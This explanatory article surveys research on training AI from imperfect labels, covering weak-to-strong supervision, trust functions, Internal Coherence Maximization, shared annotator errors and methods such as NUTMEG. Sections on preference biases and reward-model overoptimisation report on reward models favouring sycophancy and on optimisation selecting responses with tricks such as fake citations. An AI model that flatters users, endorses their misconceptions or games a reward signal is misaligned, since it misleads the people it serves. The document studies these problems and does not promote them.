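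Suppose the true coefficients of two features are 3 and 0, but noise in the teacher's own training data led it to learn 3 and 1. If the student is trained on one teacher-labelled example that varies only in the first feature, it learns 3 for that feature and leaves the other at 0, which is more accurate than the teacher. If a second example varies in the second feature, the student also learns the teacher's incorrect coefficient of 1. In larger problems, the number of examples with which the student outperforms the teacher depends on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary, and there can be two separate ranges where it does so.

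Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found the same pattern in language models, where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the gain. When a student beats its teacher, this therefore doesn't prove that the student had hidden knowledge from pretraining, because training on a limited number of labels can by itself filter out some of the teacher's errors.

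### Keeping only the labels likely to be right

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) filtered the teacher's labels before training the student. A trust function is a small network that takes the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. It needs some gold labels for training, but they can come from a different dataset. For general knowledge, the researchers trained it on one multiple-choice benchmark and applied it to five others. They then trained the student on the labels with the highest scores.

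The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The first two rows are averages over the five benchmarks, and the last is for competition mathematics.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion and 13 billion parameters | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
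| Qwen3, 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion and 8 billion | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |

On the knowledge tasks, trusted weak labels were statistically as good as the same number of gold labels for five of the eight model pairs, better for one and worse for two.

All three students in the table were far more accurate than their teachers before training, so beating the teacher is little evidence of the labels' quality. With randomly chosen weak labels, the OLMo2 student would recover 83% of the performance gap by the 2023 definition, even though training added less than a point to its accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure how much the student improves on its accuracy before this training, as a share of the improvement from gold labels. By that measure, randomly chosen weak labels recovered 12% and trusted ones 96%.

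The filter helped OLMo2 much more than Qwen3, whose students learned well from unfiltered labels. A simpler filter ranks labels by the teacher's confidence after five worked examples in the prompt. It did nearly as well for the large Qwen3 student (86.5%), but not for the OLMo2 one (77.9%). In the mathematics task, where training used reinforcement learning, random weak labels already provided most of the benefit. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning can work despite many wrong answers. Trust functions became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, so a project needs gold labels for a similar task.

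### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best one

Filtering assumes that more accurate labels make better training data. According to Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, that can be wrong when a project chooses between teachers, because the student copies some errors and filters out others. The earlier example, with two items whose true value is 5 and a student that must give both the same value, shows how:

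| Teacher's predictions | Teacher's error | Student's predictions | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 5 | 7 and 7 | 4 |
| 8 and 4 | 5 | 6 and 6 | 1 |
| 10 and 0 | 25 | 5 and 5 | 0 |

The first two teachers are equally accurate, but one produces a much better student. The third is much less accurate than either but produces the best student, because its errors cancel and the student cannot copy them. In Li and Cai's example, the teachers' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Both student errors are higher than in the table because their student can't represent the truth exactly.

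The best weights for combining teachers also depend on which of their errors the student will inherit, whereas methods in the Dawid-Skene family estimate how accurate each labeller is. Li and Cai proved that weighting teachers by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured relative to the error that better weights could remove.

Unlabelled data isn't enough to choose between the teachers. In the table, the first two teachers lead to students that predict 7 and 6. The second student is better if the true value is 5, and the first is better if it is 8, but the teachers' predictions are the same in both cases. The number of gold labels needed to choose depends on how the candidate students differ, not on how many features they use. A project could train a student on each teacher's labels and compare the students on a small gold set. Li and Cai's exact results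 cover only squared error and linear training on fixed features. Full fine-tuning breaks their assumptions, though the basic problem probably remains.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

If the labels only point to a concept that the model already represents, it might be possible to do without them. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced in 2025, has a pretrained model label a dataset itself and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. The score of a labelled dataset D is

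U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

To calculate P, the method takes each example in turn, puts the other examples and their labels in the prompt, and records the log probability the model gives to the example's own label. P is the sum of these log probabilities. I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct, or "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both marked true. The weight α is usually between 20 and 50.

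Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples, typically eight, at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most probable, given all the current labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and take the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by δ, keep the change with probability exp(−δ/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks towards 0.01, so that harmful changes become rarer.
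5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Step 3 is necessary because the score alone barely penalises contradictions. One contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, since it counts in both orders. With α = 50, raising the probability of a single label from 90% to 94% more than offsets this. Without any consistency checks, the search can also give every example the same label, which makes each label very easy to predict. This almost always happened on preference pairs but rarely on factual questions.

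### How ICM compares with human and gold labels

The researchers tested ICM on solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and preference pairs (Alpaca). The table gives the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on each kind of label. The last task in the table is to decide which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | Gold labels | Single human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
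|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, ICM labels were almost as useful as gold labels. The comparison with human labels is on Alpaca, where each training pair had one annotator's label and the test labels were majority votes of four people. ICM leads there by 2.5 points, but with 933 test pairs, each score has a margin of error of about three points. The lead is therefore weaker evidence than the small differences between training runs suggest.

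The gender task compares the model with people directly, using what the posts' writers had said about themselves as gold labels. Five annotators were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, while the model reached about 80%. That difference is too large to be due to chance. But these were ordinary annotators, and the researchers chose the task because they expected pretrained models to be much better at it than people.

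ICM also needs a capable model. On TruthfulQA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama did moderately worse with ICM labels than with gold labels, while the 70-billion-parameter model did about equally well with both. The starting labels matter less because the search can correct them later. Even when all of them were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

### A production test with Claude 4 Sonnet

The researchers then used ICM in a setting close to commercial training. The pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 preference pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. They then used each reward model to train a separate assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

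On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that the human labels were more accurate for mathematics and coding, where answers are easier to check. On chat, the assistant learned about 2.5 times as fast with the ICM reward model. That doesn't show that this reward model was more accurate, because Razin and colleagues found that the spread of the scores also affects the speed of learning.

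The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, not from people. If the two Claude models share preferences that people lack, the scores could favour the assistant trained on Claude's own labels. The test therefore shows that ICM can replace human labels without lowering the score from a strong reward model, but not whether users would like the two assistants equally.

### The poems about the sun

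The researchers also designed a task that ICM should fail. They created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. They asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

The model could detect whether a poem contained the word "sun", but it had no indication that this was the wanted concept. ICM finds labels that fit together according to the model's existing concept of a good poem, and nothing in the prompt connected that concept to the sun. Even a few human labels would have provided some information about the preference. ICM can therefore replace human labels for widely shared concepts such as correct arithmetic, but not for a company's particular policy or one user's taste, unless the prompt describes them.

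The model can also label by a clear concept other than the intended one. The paper cites Farquhar and colleagues (2023), who argue that unsupervised methods often fail to find what a model knows because many prominent features of a text satisfy simple consistency rules equally well. Predicting each label from all the others rules out some of these features, but a common human misconception could also produce labels that are predictable from one another.

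*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes when methods like ICM should work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers, so the most coherent set is also the one with the shortest description under that model. It proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well. The preference for the sun fails this condition because nothing in ordinary writing about poetry makes it likely.

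Another theory connects self-labelling to the geometry of misfit. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) calls a model coherent if it gives consistent outputs for equivalent inputs. Its method replaces an incoherent model with the nearest coherent one, as measured by a Bregman divergence. Suppose a judge gives a 70% chance that A is better than B, but a 60% chance that B is better than A when the order is reversed. The nearest consistent pair, by squared distance, is 55% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 80% and 20%, the summed squared error falls from 0.17 to 0.125. As in the earlier triangle, this works because the truth is in the set of consistent answers. The method would not change a judge that gave 30% and 70%, because those answers are already consistent, even though they are badly wrong.

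### Replications and moral judgements

The researchers found their results suspiciously good, so they removed the labels from the data files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, the public benchmarks and their answers may have been in the pretraining data. The researchers could not check this for Llama, but they say the production data was certainly not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data.

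*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements with four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On about 2,000 everyday judgements from the Norm Bank collection, ICM labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

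The results on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by type of moral reasoning, were uneven. On commonsense judgements, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% with the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% with Mistral. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, it raised accuracy only from 52% to 60% with Llama and from 49% to 60% with Mistral. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another possible reason is that many of these pairs differ only slightly, in ways the models don't represent clearly.

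The gold labels in both collections are human judgements, and much of ETHICS includes only items on which annotators largely agreed. High accuracy therefore shows that a model can reproduce common moral opinions without seeing labels for them, but does not show that its moral judgements are right.

Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced social bias. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities and checked whether models affirmed that each group has each right. Pretrained models failed on 12.0% of the statements, chat models on 9.9% and ICM on 4.1%. But a labeller that always answered "true" would make no errors on this test, and ICM tends to give every item the same label when its consistency checks are too weak. Adding false statements about the same groups would show whether the lower failure rate reflects less bias or only a stronger tendency to answer "true".

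## Errors that annotators share, and disagreements that are not errors

Averaging labels, weighting annotators and filtering can't remove a mistake that most annotators share. These methods also assume that every item has a correct label. Questions of taste or values may not have one, so a project that treats minority labels as noise may discard real opinions.

### Why more labels do not correct a shared error

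Suppose annotators in a two-class task are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the items and 30% of the time on the rest. A single annotator is right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of all items. A model that learns the most common label for each kind of item gets the first group entirely right and the second entirely wrong, so it scores 80%. More labels from the same annotators can't raise that score.

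Now suppose annotators are right 45% of the time on the harder items. A single annotator then scores 81%. The model still scores 80% because it gets every harder item wrong, so it is less accurate than the people it learned from.

Votes among independent annotators level off at the same point:

| Labels per item | Annotators right on 30% of hard items | Annotators right on 45% of hard items |
|---|---|---|
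| One | 78% | 81% |
| Majority of seven | 82% | 88% |
| Majority of a very large crowd | 80% | 80% |

A majority vote among seven annotators removes most of the random errors on easy items. On hard items, where most annotators are wrong, the correct label still sometimes wins by chance. That almost never happens with a large crowd, so adding annotators eventually makes the labels worse.

The example assumes that the model can tell the harder items from the easy ones. If it can't, it may apply what it learned from the easy items to the hard ones and get some of them right. Something like this may explain why strong students in the weak-to-strong experiments avoided some of their teachers' mistakes.

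A test that uses majority votes as its gold labels would miss errors that most annotators share, and users' impressions can be misleading too. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted shoppers' sentences by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult ones and one on sentences that nobody could classify. The harder the sentences a classifier got wrong, the more accurate people thought it was. A model that has learned human mistakes may therefore seem better than it is.

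### Biases in human preferences

Annotators can share a preference for features that make a response more pleasant but not better. One example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They used these features to predict which response annotators had preferred, and were right on 71.3% of held-out pairs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

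A response should agree with a user who is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates users' valid claims from invalid ones. A language model rated how much each response agreed with the user, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

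| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap, all pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

With ties excluded, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference is harmless because it occurs when the user is right. But the 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena is worrying because visitors there favoured responses that endorsed invalid moral claims.

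A preference for longer responses is harder to classify as a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people have this preference, and that correcting for length substantially changes the rankings of language models. But people sometimes have good reason to want a longer answer. The paper cites Bu and colleagues (2025), who tested two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Suppressing length can also push training towards other biases, most likely flattery or a confident tone.

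### How reward models enlarge small preferences

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models and language-model judges on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. They had a language model rewrite responses to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across both kinds of model, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

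Part of this contrast comes from the design, since the rewriting exaggerated each feature and people may like moderate amounts of it. But the training data also contained small preferences for some of the features. When only one of two responses used jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the two, a reward model trained on these choices would score the response with jargon only about 0.18 points higher, but it would rank that response first 100% of the time.

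The reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, but the language models used as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. Replacing annotators with a model judge can therefore make a bias worse. Extra training on pairs in which the exaggerated response was labelled as worse reduced the reward models' conflicts with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%.

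Newer reward models still reward sycophancy, but less than older ones did. All five reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) showed a statistically significant bias towards agreement with the user, but the bias was much smaller in the four recent models than in an older one based on DeBERTa.

### Why optimisation finds the remaining errors

A reward model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus some error. Choosing the response with the highest score therefore selects partly for quality and partly for errors in the response's favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, the real share of any gain in score is

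variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain is real. Quality still rises under these assumptions, but it can fall if a few unusual responses have very large errors. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a fake citation, that gets it a very high score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so it hardly affects the reward model's accuracy. If a developer generates four responses and keeps the best-scoring one, at least one of the four contains the trick 0.4% of the time. With 1,000 responses, this happens 63% of the time, and the developer will then keep a response that contains the trick. A less accurate reward model with only small errors could give better results.

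Gao and colleagues measured this effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always choosing the response with the higher gold score, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then used these to select the best of up to 60,000 responses, or to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. For selecting the best of n responses, it followed

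R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the output from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. More training data raised the gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but using four times as much new data helped substantially.

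The labels in this experiment contained no errors, so the decline came entirely from what the smaller reward models had failed to learn. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* works out how much optimisation a dataset can support. With M comparisons, and K as the limit on how far training may move the language model (its KL divergence from the starting point), the achievable gain grows roughly as

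√min(ln M, K)

The limit K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles that logarithm but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Both studies treat the labeller's preferences as the truth. If real annotators share a bias, more comparisons bring the reward model closer to the biased preference.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a language model, instructed to agree with the user, write 4,096 responses to each. They then selected the best response using either the Claude 2 reward model or an ideal one that always ranked truthful responses highest.

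| Hardest misconceptions | Selected response agrees with the misconception |
|---|---|
| Ideal reward model | about 25% |
| Claude 2 reward model | about 75% |

The ideal reward model fails only when none of the candidate responses is truthful. So for about half of these misconceptions, a truthful response was available and the Claude 2 reward model ranked a false one above it. Yet in direct comparisons on the hardest misconceptions, it ranked a correction with an explanation above a persuasive false answer 55% of the time. The two tests used different responses, but they suggest how much worse a reward model can do when it has to select from thousands of candidates. Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model still reduced sycophancy across the whole set of misconceptions, but by much less than optimising against the ideal one.

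In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how a preference shared by annotators affects a model's behaviour. In ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of optimisation. Suppose annotators prefer agreement with a mistaken user to a correction 60% of the time. Agreement then earns a reward ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher than correction does. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time, it will agree 39% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10.

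Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts in which the user was wrong. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the best of more responses made a language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the increase, but they didn't test it, and it requires a reliable way to detect when a response endorses a false belief.

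### Mistakes and differences in standards

An annotator who prefers an answer without noticing that it gives a wrong date has made a mistake, but preferring a blunt answer to a gentle one is not an error. To separate the two, a project can ask whether the annotator would change the label after seeing the relevant facts and rereading the guideline. Consistency is weaker evidence. Careless errors are scattered and values lead to consistent choices, but an annotator who has misread the guideline will also choose consistently.

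Optimisation can also amplify a majority's taste. If 60% of people prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones, strong optimisation can make a language model blunt with nearly everyone. The model then gives most of the 40% the style they like less, even though nobody mislabelled anything.

Preferences also depend on the setting in which people compare responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the gap in favour of agreement was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8), but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5). They suggest that people judged from different points of view. Chatbot Arena's visitors chose between answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user, and Community Alignment asked people in five countries to compare responses for a study of diverse values. The datasets also contain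 different conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions or the people.

### How NUTMEG separates carelessness from group differences

Methods in the Dawid-Skene family treat an annotator who often departs from the consensus as unreliable, even if that person belongs to a minority with a consistent view of its own. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, instead allow each group of annotators to have its own correct label for each item. A project assigns annotators to groups, for example by age, and the method assumes that labels arise as follows:

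1. Each group has one correct label for each item, which may differ from another group's.
2. An annotator pays attention to an item with probability θ, and then gives the group's correct label.
3. Otherwise, the annotator ignores the item and chooses according to personal habit, such as always picking the first option.

The method estimates everyone's θ and the groups' labels together. People get a low θ if they often disagree with their own group, but not if they disagree only with other groups. Suppose one member of a group calls a message rude, both labels were equally likely beforehand, and careless choices are coin tosses. If 90% of that person's choices are careful (θ = 0.9), the chance that the group's label is "rude" is 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 95%. If θ is 0.2, the chance is 60%.

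Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, with five labels on each of 500 items. NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one correct label for everyone. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older methods recovered the majority's labels but got more of the minority's wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels.

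Recovering the opinions of a smaller minority takes many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 were not enough. If annotators are assigned at random, about 59% of items with five labels have none from a 10% minority, as do 21% of items with 15 labels. Recruiting more people from the small group is therefore cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone.

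The simulated annotators behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, which makes this an easy test. NUTMEG still overestimated how often the groups disagreed when disagreement was rare, so it can find differences that don't exist.

NUTMEG's results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people whose gender, age, race and education were known. They trained a classifier with a separate output for each group, then compared its predicted probabilities with labels from new annotators in the same group. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave closer predictions than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that opinions about offensiveness varied more between individuals than between demographic groups.

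### Grouping annotators by how they label

If demographic groups don't match the real differences between annotators, a project can group annotators by their labels instead. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measure how much each pair of annotators agrees, then cluster the annotators into three or five groups. Each item gets a majority label from each group. A model learns to predict every group's label, and a vote among these predictions gives the final answer.

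They tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages. The table shows average F1, counting each class equally, for training on overall majority labels and for a network with a separate output for each group.

| Task | Majority labels | Separate outputs for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 54.1 |
| Emotion | 45.1 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 73.9 |

The test labels were majority votes, so the scores don't show whether the method represents minority views. Part of the gain comes from a weak baseline. On the English and isiZulu hate speech datasets, the model trained on majority labels scored about the same as giving every item the same label would. Leaving out those two datasets reduces the average gain for hate speech from about 13 points to 6. In many of the datasets, each annotator formed a separate group, so only some of the results test clustering.

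### Whether to aggregate subjective labels

One view is that annotators are imperfect observers of a shared standard, and that aggregating their labels recovers it. This is plainly right for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, as Belay and colleagues accept. Aggregation can also help with subjective tasks, because individual labels reflect carelessness as well as opinion. In the politeness experiment by Ivey and colleagues, even training on a simple majority vote often worked better than training on everyone's raw labels.

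The opposing position is that a majority vote erases the judgements of smaller groups and presents the largest group's view as the truth. In the NUTMEG simulations, methods that assumed a single truth could also give careful annotators low competence scores. A project that used those scores to choose its staff might dismiss people for disagreeing.

Even if a project keeps each group's labels, someone must still decide which of them a system should follow. Ivey and colleagues cite a finding by Sap and colleagues (2022) that conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. NUTMEG could record these lower toxicity ratings as correct for that group, but a moderator must still either remove the comment or leave it up. If a majority vote decides, the outcome depends on who happened to be in the annotator pool. A project should at least keep the individual labels, because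 it can always combine them later but can't recover them from a majority vote.

### Tests that can expose a shared error

Outcomes, where they exist, are the most independent check on annotators' labels. A biopsy can show that every radiologist misread a scan, and running a program can show that the code annotators preferred doesn't work. But outcomes are often available only for selected cases. If doctors take biopsies only from patients whose scans look suspicious, the results can't reveal cancers that every radiologist missed.

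Adjudicators with more time or better tools can find errors that come from missing knowledge. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues had no internet access, and they preferred the truthful response less reliably when the misconception was harder. Annotators in the Skywork project improved the reward model much more when they could look up facts. Adjudicators should check a random sample that includes unanimous labels, since shared errors are most likely to be there. If they find no errors in 300 unanimous items, the error rate among such items is probably below 1%, unless the adjudicators make the same mistakes as the annotators.

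Annotators from other groups can reveal a bias that the first group can't see in itself. If the new annotators disagree with the first group on one kind of item, researchers still have to find out why. They can show both groups the relevant facts and ask them to label the items again. If the disagreement disappears, it probably came from a mistake, while if it persists, the groups may be applying different standards.

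For sycophancy, the most useful outside annotators may be people who didn't write the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that annotators favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own questions, because a person with a misconception is likely to choose the response that repeats it. They didn't test this, but a project could by having the prompt's author and other people label the same pairs of responses.
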